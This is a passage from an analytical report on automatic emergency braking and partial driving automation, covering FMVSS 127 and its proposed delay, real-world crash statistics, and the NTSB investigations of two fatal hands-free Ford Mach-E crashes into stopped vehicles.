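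The government's ratings have changed more slowly. NHTSA runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which rates new cars for buyers. NHTSA (2025) states that the programme added automatic emergency braking in 2015, for model year 2018 cars. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to add pedestrian braking and evaluate existing features more strictly from model year 2026. It later postponed those changes to model year 2027.

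### The US standard and the proposed delay

A car with a poor rating can still be sold. The new US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), would set a legal minimum for every new car and light truck, and it covers speeds well above those in the ratings.

| Hazard | Car's speed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Up to about 50 mph | Avoid contact, even if the driver does not brake |
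| Vehicle ahead | About 50 to 62 mph | Avoid contact, with the car adding force to the driver's braking |
| Vehicle ahead | About 62 to 90 mph | Brake automatically, with no set reduction in speed |
| Pedestrian | Up to about 45 mph | Brake automatically, with detection in daylight and darkness |

FMVSS 127 requires fully automatic braking to avoid a crash only up to 50 mph, as AAA points out, though summaries of the standard often omit this limit. From there to 62 mph, the tests involve *dynamic brake support*, in which the driver presses the pedal and the car brakes harder. This doesn't help a driver who never presses the pedal, as happened in both Ford crashes. The NTSB assumed that the car could stop itself from 62 mph when it estimated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at 39 mph. If the car could only just stop itself from 50 mph, it would hit at about 55 mph.

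The standard would still be a large improvement on the voluntary pledge. NHTSA projected that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. AAA supported it, even though none of the cars in AAA's own tests could avoid a crash at 55 mph.

In 2024, NHTSA refused most of the carmakers' requests, but it clarified the rules for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a history of the dispute by lawyers at the US firm Nelson Mullins, quotes John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, as calling NHTSA's response "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive.

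The alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The government asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the standard. According to Harris and colleagues, the Department of Transportation told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years.

NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the main deadline to September 2031 and give small manufacturers, and companies that finish or modify vehicles, until September 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

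NHTSA's main reason for a delay is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", in the words of its administrator, Jonathan Morrison. The agency cites preliminary NCAP tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. It argues that a delay would keep carmakers from putting unready systems on the road and give them time to make the systems reliable enough for drivers to trust.

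This account can be consistent with the institute's report of rapid progress, because carmakers could have improved a great deal at 43 mph, the fastest speed IIHS tests, and still be some way from meeting the federal standard. The standard goes up to 62 mph, where a car needs about twice as much distance to stop, and it also requires cars to detect pedestrians in the dark.

The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a procedure to check that a car detects a malfunction in its braking system and alerts the driver. That check would help when equipment breaks, but not when a working system is used beyond its designed limits.

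Safety campaigners object to the extra time. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that the industry already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too. It does not want NHTSA to weaken any other part of the standard.

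The 90% figure is a weak argument, because a car can count towards it even if its system only slows it from 25 mph to 15 mph. The comparison with driverless cars is not much stronger, because their developers can fit more expensive sensors than most buyers of ordinary cars would pay for. AAA notes that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is still limited to small numbers of premium models.

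The argument about time is better. Carmakers have known the required speeds since 2024, and the results at 43 mph suggest that many of them can improve when they have a definite target. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean roughly 720 preventable deaths, or fewer if many manufacturers comply early.

NHTSA could instead split the deadline, keeping 2029 for braking for vehicles ahead at speeds up to about 45 mph, which the better cars already manage on the track, and allowing until 2031 for higher speeds and for pedestrians in the dark. The makers of the seven vehicles that IIHS rated poor in 2025 would then have to catch up sooner than under the current proposal, but pedestrians at night would wait just as long.

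## Crash statistics and driving records

Researchers study what happens on public roads by comparing crashes among cars with and without a feature, or by putting recorders in a few cars to see how people drive.

### Rear-end crashes

The largest count is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine makers to police crash reports from 16 states. It estimated that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

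Police reports don't show how far each car had driven, so PARTS used *quasi-induced exposure*. This method assumes that automatic braking does not affect how often other drivers run into the back of a car, and uses the number of those crashes as a stand-in for the amount of driving. Cars with the feature hit the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a raw reduction of 58%. Some of that reduction is because the cars with the feature were newer and had different drivers. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49%.

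The method would exaggerate the benefit if, as carmakers have warned, false braking caused other drivers to run into cars with the feature. MITRE (2025), the non-profit that runs the partnership, checked this against mileage data and found that other drivers hit cars with the feature no more often per mile than cars without it, and possibly less often. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* gives the mileage-based reduction as 50%, against 48% by the usual method. These results support NHTSA in the dispute over false braking, at least for existing cars. They do not show what would happen in cars built to stop from 62 mph, and they do not count false stops that end without a crash.

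The benefit also depends on how bad the crash is. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the reduction at three levels of severity.

| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
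| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The reduction grows with severity and then falls, although one would expect it to keep growing, because late braking can turn a serious crash into a minor one. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes may involve high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances "that AEB systems are not designed to address". The pattern fits a system that works only up to a certain speed, although drunk drivers alone could produce some of it. PARTS had too few crashes to get a stable estimate for deaths alone. It also counted only crashes between two vehicles. The two Ford crashes killed three drivers of stationary vehicles, so at least one of them involved more than two vehicles and falls outside that count.

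The crash data and the track tests seem to disagree about speed. PARTS found automatic braking less effective on roads with lower speed limits, while AAA's cars did worse as speed rose. Both findings could be right. Cars don't always travel at the speed limit, and some rear-end crashes on a 65 mph road happen in slow queues. Slower roads also tend to have more intersections, where PARTS found the feature less effective. And a car on a fast road may well be closing on a vehicle that is still moving, which is easier for radar to detect than AAA's stationary dummy.

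The queue explanation has a weakness: the striking cars in Kidd's sample had been travelling close to the limit on average. Police reports often lack the actual speed, so they can't settle the question. Until someone links crash reports to data from the cars' own recorders on a large scale, a deployer should not treat 49% as the reduction to expect for stopped vehicles on a motorway.

Other edges of the envelope are easier to see. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which cars with automatic braking appear in rear-end crashes more often than expected, and found three: curved roads, wintry surfaces and older drivers. Applying the same calculation as before to its counts gives these raw reductions:

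| Condition | Raw reduction |
|---|---|
| Dry road | 58% |
| Wet road | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 22% |
| Straight road | 58% |
| Curved road | 43% |
| Daylight | 58% |
| Dark, with street lighting | 50% |
| Dark, without street lighting | 49% |

These figures are too high because they leave out the adjustments that brought 58% down to 49% in the earlier study. A similar adjustment would remove most of the reduction on ice. The ranking of the conditions is probably more reliable than the numbers, although PARTS warns that snowy regions may have a different share of equipped cars. Darkness reduces the benefit much less than ice does, presumably because most vehicles have their tail lights on at night. The police reports do not separately identify the situation in which the Fords failed, approaching a stopped vehicle at high speed in the dark.

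The road data agree with track tests in two other respects. Models that did not meet the criteria in NHTSA's braking tests prevented fewer crashes on the road. In one of those tests, the car approaches a slower vehicle at 45 mph. Automatic braking was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck other than a pickup. The samples for those vehicles were small, but IIHS found the same weakness with motorcycles on the track.

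Fleet vehicles benefited less from automatic braking than cars sold to private buyers, so a fleet operator who relies on the national average will overestimate how much protection automatic braking gives. PARTS does not explain the difference. People who drive a rental or company car may not know what its warnings mean, or they may drive in harder conditions.

All of these results describe cars built with the feature. PARTS did not know whether it was switched on at the time of the crash, so some of the crashes recorded for cars with automatic braking may have happened with the system off. The data don't include near misses, and many minor crashes go unreported. PARTS also publishes only pooled results, with at least three makers in each class of vehicle, so a buyer can't use them to tell which brand does best on a fast road.

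### Pedestrians, darkness and fast roads

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), a study by an IIHS researcher, found that automatic braking has sharper limits with pedestrians. It compared cars with and without pedestrian braking among models that offered it as an option, which avoids comparing new designs with old ones. It used both quasi-induced exposure and the number of crashes per insured vehicle. According to DriveSmartBC, a Canadian road-safety site, the study estimated that pedestrian braking reduced all pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27% and those causing injury by 29% to 30%. These are ranges of estimates, not confidence intervals.

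The averages combine conditions in which the feature reduced crashes and conditions in which Cicchino found no sign that it did. It reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark with artificial lighting. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with and without it had the same crash risk on unlit roads at night. *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested* reports a 32% reduction where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, but there was no reduction at limits of 50 mph or more. There was also no evidence of a benefit while the car was turning.

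IIHS also tested eight vehicles in the dark on a track, with similar results. Streetsblog USA (2022) reports that good headlights did not make up for poor street lighting in those tests, and that cars with radar detected pedestrians no better than cars with cameras alone. Adding a second kind of sensor does not by itself make these systems reliable in the dark.

The result on unlit roads is also evidence about risk compensation. If drivers relied on pedestrian braking and paid less attention everywhere, cars with the feature should hit more pedestrians than other cars in places where it does not work. Cicchino found no such increase. That counts against a large effect, but a small one could go undetected because crashes on unlit roads are only part of the sample. Drivers may also behave differently with a feature they rarely notice than with one they use throughout a journey.

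In January 2025, a PARTS study produced a much lower estimate for pedestrian braking, a 9% reduction in crashes (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%), with no clear variation by light or speed limit. The two studies covered slightly different sets of crashes, because PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters and in wheelchairs, whom some systems may not be designed to detect. The raw counts in PARTS give a reduction of 26%, close to Cicchino's 27%, but adjusting for the car, driver and conditions removes about two-thirds of it. Because the estimate changes so much with these adjustments, neither 9% nor 27% deserves much confidence as a general figure.

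The newer counts from PARTS also don't reproduce Cicchino's pattern by lighting. They imply a reduction of 29% on unlit roads and 25% in daylight, but these figures are unadjusted and only 804 of the crashes happened on unlit roads. The track tests, including NHTSA's preliminary ones, should carry more weight on the effect of lighting, because a tester can change the lighting while keeping everything else the same.

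Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, concluded that current systems do not protect pedestrians and cyclists well enough at today's speed limits. Among the pedestrians and cyclists who were hit, injuries were just as severe whether or not the car had automatic braking. This is surprising, since even late braking should soften the impact. Perhaps the systems often did not brake in those crashes, or perhaps they prevented the milder crashes, leaving the ones that were hardest to avoid.

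### How people drive with cruise control and Level 2 systems

Adaptive cruise control has more chance to change how people drive than emergency braking does, because it works for most of a long journey and the driver chooses its speed. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) observed 40 drivers for about four weeks in cars with adaptive cruise control, some of which also had lane centring. They compared driving with the systems on and off.

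| Mode | Probability of speeding | Average amount over the limit when speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 77% | 6.1 mph |
| Adaptive cruise control | 95% | 7.0 mph |
| Cruise control with lane centring | 96% | 7.1 mph |

The difference in speed is modest. If drivers who were not speeding are treated as driving exactly at the limit, the average excess rises from about 4.7 mph in manual driving to 6.7 mph with cruise control. On a road with a 65 mph limit, the extra 2 mph adds about 6% to the braking distance. The effect matters more when it takes a car past the speed at which a feature stops working. For example, a Mach-E driver who sets cruise control to 72 mph instead of 65 mph loses the car's response to stationary vehicles.

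Because the study compared manual and assisted driving, its result does not depend on whether cautious or reckless people buy cruise control. It could still reflect when people switch the system on. A driver in a hurry on an empty road might both speed and use cruise control, without either causing the other. The researchers looked only at free-flowing traffic, which removes the most obvious difference but does not account for the driver's mood or the time of day. A causal link is still plausible, since a driver who sets cruise control to 72 mph will hold that speed for miles, while a driver using the pedal will vary in speed. In IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), Monfort accepts that cruise control has some safety benefits but warns that drivers might cancel them out by misusing it.

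Forty drivers over four weeks are too few to support conclusions about crashes. Driving records like these show how people behave, including the many risky moments that end harmlessly and never reach a police report. Crash statistics cover the rare bad outcomes but contain little about the behaviour that led to them.

Driving records can also show whether people use these features on the roads they are meant for. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* reports that drivers used automation for a far smaller share of their miles off freeways than on them. In the Range Rover Evoque, for example, adaptive cruise control was on for 7% of miles on major non-freeway roads. Most drivers therefore seem to have a rough idea of where the systems are meant to be used. But 7% is still a lot of driving past traffic lights and stop signs, which these systems do not respond to.

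Some of that use results from poor instructions. IIHS notes that manuals sometimes say only that a system is for "highway use", without explaining whether a fast road with intersections counts as a highway.

Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using partial automation received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. A hands-off warning is weak evidence of inattention, because a driver can watch the road with loose hands or read a phone while holding the wheel. But the frequency of these warnings shows that drivers routinely break the system's conditions in ordinary use, so a developer cannot assume that the typical driver always follows the instructions.

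### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Cars with partial automation usually also have emergency braking and lane departure prevention, so a low crash rate may not be due to the automation. Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) tried to separate the effects of automation from those of the other features, using crash rates per mile for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It focused on limited-access roads, which the makers designed the systems for.

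Nissan Rogues with the ProPILOT Assist system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on limited-access roads, but something other than the automation must explain at least part of that difference, either in the cars or in their owners. Cicchino found an even larger difference, 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. If the automation were preventing the crashes, the benefit should be greatest where people use it.

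Headlights are one possible explanation. According to AutoInformed, Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark. Without the comparison on slow roads, a maker could have presented the 26% figure as proof that its automation saves lives.

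For BMWs, Cicchino compared only crashes in which a car left its lane, because the cars with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing frontal crashes. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus did not have significantly fewer of these crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone. This result does not rule out a small benefit, but it gives buyers no reason to expect one.

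Insurance records show a similar pattern. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports that Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, with no further reduction from cruise control or ProPILOT Assist. For BMW and Mini cars, automatic braking accounted for a 13% reduction, and the Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction. These records are less informative than Cicchino's crash data because, as IIHS points out, they do not show the type of road or whether the system was on. Any benefit on motorways would therefore be hard to see among the many claims for minor low-speed collisions.

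These cars are now at least seven years old, and a maker could reasonably argue that its current system is better. PARTS has some newer evidence on vehicles up to model year 2023. It compared cars that steer briefly to prevent a lane departure (lane keeping) with cars that can also stay centred in the lane, which is one of the two functions of a Level 2 system. In its injury study, crashes in which a single vehicle left the road fell by 5.3% with lane keeping alone and by 4.4% with lane centring as well. For crashes with moderate injury or worse, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so lane centring had no clear extra effect in either case.

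The estimates may understate what lane centring can do when it is on, because PARTS had no data on use and drivers often leave lane systems off. They also include cars in which lane centring was not part of a full Level 2 system. But the effect a deployer gets from fitting the feature depends on how drivers actually use it, including how often they switch it off.

In the January 2025 study, PARTS found that cars with lane centring benefited least on roads with limits of 65 mph or more, although that difference did not reappear in the injury study. In the August 2026 study, it found that such cars were over-represented in road-departure crashes on roads with three lanes, or with five or more. PARTS calls this somewhat counterintuitive, because wide roads such as interstates are normally within these features' design domain. Overreliance would produce this pattern if drivers stopped watching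 the road where the system worked best, but so would a difference in who drives these cars on such roads. Crash reports can't be used to distinguish these explanations unless they record whether the system was on and what the driver was doing.

*Driving with Influence* (2026), a paper on crash factors by type of road, takes a more favourable view of Level 2 systems. It starts from the position that they have some safety benefits, though makers have largely confined them to motorways. As makers open them to more kinds of road, evidence from motorways will cover a smaller share of their use.

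## Crash investigations: two hands-free Ford cars that hit stopped vehicles

Cars sometimes record details that are missing from police reports, such as whether a driver-assistance system was on and where the driver was looking. After the two Mustang Mach-E crashes of 2024, the NTSB removed recording units from the cars and Ford decoded the data, so the agency could follow the last few seconds of each drive almost moment by moment.

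### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 pm, a 2022 Mach-E was heading east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. It was travelling at 74.7 mph, above the 70 mph limit, when it hit the back of a 1999 Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane. The Honda overturned, and its driver died.

An attentive driver had a good chance of avoiding this crash. The road was dry, straight and lit by street lights, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The NTSB thinks at least some of the Honda's lights were on. Another driver, in a car without cruise control, had avoided the Honda shortly before with a quick lane change. But traffic was light, so drivers would not have expected a stopped car, and at night it is hard to tell whether a vehicle far ahead is moving.

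Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, who had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

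### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another 2022 Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling north in the left lane of Interstate 95. It was going about 72 mph in a long-term work zone, where the limit had dropped from 55 mph to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help.

The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was just getting out, both died.

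This was a harder situation than the one in San Antonio. A curve in the road limited the clear view to about 524 feet, which gave a driver about five seconds at 71 mph, or 7.9 seconds at the posted 45 mph. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until the last moment, but the Ford's sensor record begins only two seconds before impact, too late to show whether it did.

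The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood sample also contained cannabis, though the available reports did not give the time of collection. The driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

### Why neither car braked

Both Fords were going too fast for their cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles. NHTSA puts the limit at 62 mph and the NTSB puts it at 65 mph, and both cars were above either figure. Neither agency explains the difference. A vehicle counts as "stationary" here only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so a car that slows to a stop in front of the Ford does not count.

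That left automatic emergency braking. It was switched on in both cars, and it would brake only if the combined camera and radar data reached the highest level of confidence, five on a scale from zero to five. The Philadelphia car stored the following record of the vehicle ahead:

| Time before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | Moving, 233 feet away, well to the right | 0 | None |
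| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 seconds | Stationary, 49 feet away | 0 | None |
| 0.2 seconds | Stationary, 26 feet away | 0 | None |
| Impact | Stationary | 0 | Warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which was leaving the lane. At that point the Elantra was about 209 feet from the Ford. The Ford needed about 190 feet to stop, by the braking formula used earlier, so full braking at that moment could have narrowly prevented the crash. The camera never identified a threat, and the NTSB concludes that the late detection most likely came from radar alone.

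By 0.4 seconds before impact, the strict confidence threshold hardly mattered, because the Ford had about 42 feet left and full braking over that distance would have slowed it by only about 5 mph. To save anyone, the car would have had to recognise the Elantra more than a second earlier. It may have had some sign of the Elantra that early, because the system tracks several objects at once and this record covers only the one it treats as the vehicle ahead.

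The Ford was also above the maximum speed at which it was designed to detect pedestrians, such as the person standing beside the Elantra. It was traveling at 72 mph, and the limit is 50 mph, even in daylight.

Less is known about the San Antonio crash because the unit that stores sensor data did not record it. Data from other units show that the emergency braking system was on but never requested braking. The car might have detected the Honda too late, with too little confidence, or not at all. All three possibilities are consistent with Ford's general statement that it would not expect current systems to respond in such conditions.

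### Speeds that did not match

The table below compares the speeds at which safety organisations had tested the Mach-E's protection with the speeds at which Ford let the car drive itself under supervision. It covers the tests in use when Ford built these cars.

| Test, limit or crash | Speed |
|---|---|
| Fastest US rating tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle | 25 mph |
| Fastest US rating test of the collision warning for a stopped vehicle | 45 mph |
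| Fastest European rating test for a stopped vehicle | about 50 mph |
| Cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles | 62 mph (NHTSA) or 65 mph (NTSB) |
| Philadelphia crash | 72.4 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph |
| Top speed in hands-free mode | 80 mph |
| Top speed in hands-on mode | 113 mph |

Hands-free mode therefore worked at speeds up to 30 mph above the fastest of these tests. If a driver accelerated past 80 mph, the automation stayed on but switched to hands-on mode, which works on most roads with suitable lane markings. At the 113 mph limit, a car needs about 460 feet to stop. The NTSB calls that limit clearly excessive, though it played no part in either crash.

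The Mach-E also had a speed-limit assistant, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which gets the limit from road signs and a digital map and adjusts the cruising speed to match. Drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, and could use BlueCruise without it. In San Antonio, the Ford was about 5 mph over the limit, a speed the driver could have set with the assistant on or off.

In Philadelphia, the NTSB infers that the assistant was off, because the car was traveling at 72 mph, more than 20 mph above the posted limit of 45 mph. This is probably right, but it assumes that the camera had read the work-zone signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed the assistant to operate at up to 75 mph. The car did not record whether the assistant was on or what limit it had detected.

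Even with the assistant on and the signs read correctly, the most permissive setting would have let the Ford approach the Elantra at 65 mph. At that speed, cruise control would not have responded to the stopped car if the disputed cut-off is 62 mph, but it could have slowed if the cut-off applies only above 65 mph and the sensors recognised the Elantra.

BlueCruise made no other changes for the work zone, such as lowering its top speed or requiring more attention from the driver. Closed or very narrow lanes usually end hands-free driving, but these lanes had narrowed only from 12 feet to 11, which was within Ford's limits.

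Neither crash required a part to fail. Cruise control held its set speed, emergency braking did not activate on weak evidence, and the map correctly placed both cars on approved highways. But the design did not tie the car's maximum driving speed to the maximum speed at which it could recognise a stopped vehicle.

Ford could have created that link by capping BlueCruise at, for example, 60 mph. It could reasonably have objected that few customers would want such a feature on a highway with a 70 mph limit, and that a car moving much more slowly than surrounding traffic is also a hazard. But if the car cruises at speeds too high for it to detect stopped vehicles, avoiding them depends on the driver, and therefore on the system that checks whether the driver is watching.

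### Why the driver monitor saw nothing wrong

In San Antonio, the monitoring unit recorded the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second. The NTSB used those records to reconstruct the last five seconds before the crash. The distances here assume a steady speed of 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | about 153 feet |
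| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | about 44 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | about 175 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | about 44 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | about 110 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | about 22 feet |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, but the monitor classified the driver as attentive the whole time, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second limit applies only when the driver looks away continuously, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. In principle, a driver could alternate between looking at the screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds for an hour without a warning, while watching the road 4% of the time.

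The glances were also badly timed. To avoid the crash, the driver had to notice the Honda about 3.9 seconds before impact, leaving two seconds to respond and 1.9 seconds to brake. But the driver was looking at the screen then. If the driver had noticed the Honda at the start of the next glance at the road and braked fully two seconds later, the Ford would still have hit it, but at roughly 30 mph.

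A stricter monitor might not have prevented the crash. This one detected the driver looking away twice and sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead and in plain view. The driver presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but was looking at the screen again three seconds later. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

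Euro NCAP now sets a tougher test for a top rating. A monitor must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, or when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that total. A 0.2-second look mostly shows that the driver's eyes moved. The longer look may matter more than the extra warnings, because it gives the driver some chance to see that the car ahead is getting bigger.

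The Philadelphia driver got around the monitor differently, perhaps unintentionally. The car sounded one alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking ahead through the windscreen. But the monitor's only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver's left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

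In November 2024, NTSB investigators tried to reproduce this in a parked Mach-E. A test driver sat in the same position and held a phone at the top of the wheel, first horizontally and then vertically. Both times, when the driver looked at the phone, the monitor classified the gaze as directed at the windscreen. When the driver put the phone away and looked at a marker on top of the wheel, the monitor correctly classified the gaze as off the road.

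The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. It estimates where the driver is looking, and a phone in the line of sight is in almost the same direction as the road.

The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the one in the crash, but it shows that the gap exists. It does not prove that the Philadelphia driver was reading a phone, and the NTSB says only that phone use was likely. Phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but police could not download the phone's data, so the driver may have been using another app.

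The monitor also could not detect that the driver was drunk, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness and lack of alertness from how the driver steers, so it stops working when BlueCruise takes over the steering. That is also when an inattentive driver is hardest to notice by other means.

### Causes, blame and Ford's reply

The NTSB listed the driver's role first in both of its formal findings. It determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because overreliance on the automation had led to distraction, likely by the navigation system. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

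The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stopped vehicles because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. Investigators attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Speeding contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit assistant properly with BlueCruise, which let the car speed in a work zone.

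This order reflects the division of labour at Level 2, where the driver is responsible for watching the road, rather than how easy each factor would be to change. The same investigation cites decades of research showing that people are poor at supervising automation, and a maker can change a speed cap far more easily than human attention. In the agency's announcement of its findings (NTSB, 2026), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy put the duty on manufacturers and regulators: "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology."

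Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and said it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to the trade outlet CBT News. The point about alcohol is fair for the Philadelphia crash, but it does not help explain the one in San Antonio, where the driver showed no sign of intoxication and knew the system well.

Ford also told the NTSB that it balances missed obstacles against false braking in the same way as the rest of the industry. That may well be true, but it would mean the problem extends beyond Ford. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes similar crashes into stopped vehicles involving another company's driver-assistance software.

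False braking may also not be dangerous enough to justify such caution. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation because it had found little evidence of a hazard. But Teslas use different hardware and software, and a Ford with a lower threshold might brake falsely more often or harder.

The NTSB also praised parts of BlueCruise. Ford uses *geofencing*, in which the car checks its location and allows hands-free driving only on approved highways. The agency had urged other carmakers to adopt such limits after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. It also considers it better to monitor drivers with both an eye-tracking camera and a steering-wheel sensor than with the wheel sensor alone. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

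Both crashes happened with these strengths in place. Geofencing enforced one operating limit, the type of road, and both Fords were on roads that Ford had approved. It did not address the combination of speed, darkness and a stopped vehicle.

The agency faulted Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so. It also criticised the optional speed-limit assistant, its 20 mph allowance and the use of hands-free mode in work zones with reduced limits. The agency based its recommendations on these criticisms and on the weaknesses of the driver monitor.

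### From two crashes to 129,222 cars

Two well-documented crashes can show what is possible. In San Antonio, an experienced and apparently sober owner hit a stopped car without any braking on a lit highway that Ford had approved, and investigators found no mechanical defect. Such a crash therefore doesn't require a drunk driver or an unsuitable road.

These two crashes cannot show how often hands-free Fords hit stopped vehicles. The NTSB investigated them because people had died, and no one has counted the times a Mach-E in hands-free mode approached a stopped vehicle and the driver braked in time. Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. That total is probably too low, since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from investigators.

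The finding of overreliance is also less certain than the account of the sensors, because no record can show what either driver would have done in a car without BlueCruise. People look at navigation screens and phones in ordinary cars too, and alcohol alone might explain why the Philadelphia driver did not react. The NTSB's view has some support, since both drivers had ignored the road long enough to set off earlier alerts, and field studies find that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when a Level 2 system is on.

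NHTSA is better able to look for a pattern, because it can demand data on every similar vehicle. It opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, on 17 January 2025. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* explains that the agency must take the step of an engineering analysis before it can decide on a recall.

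For the first stage, NHTSA also gathered reports on other Ford and Lincoln models with partial automation, about 2.5 million vehicles in all. It found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of problems that did not end in a crash. Apart from the two fatal collisions, four of the crashes were frontal impacts with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. Two of those involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, but the other two involved models that have only the hands-on system, so the weakness is not confined to hands-free driving.

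The risk cannot be calculated from six collisions among 2.5 million vehicles without also knowing how far people drove with the systems on and how often they met a stopped vehicle. NHTSA concluded that poor detection of stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes and in several near misses. It planned to test vehicles and to study whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

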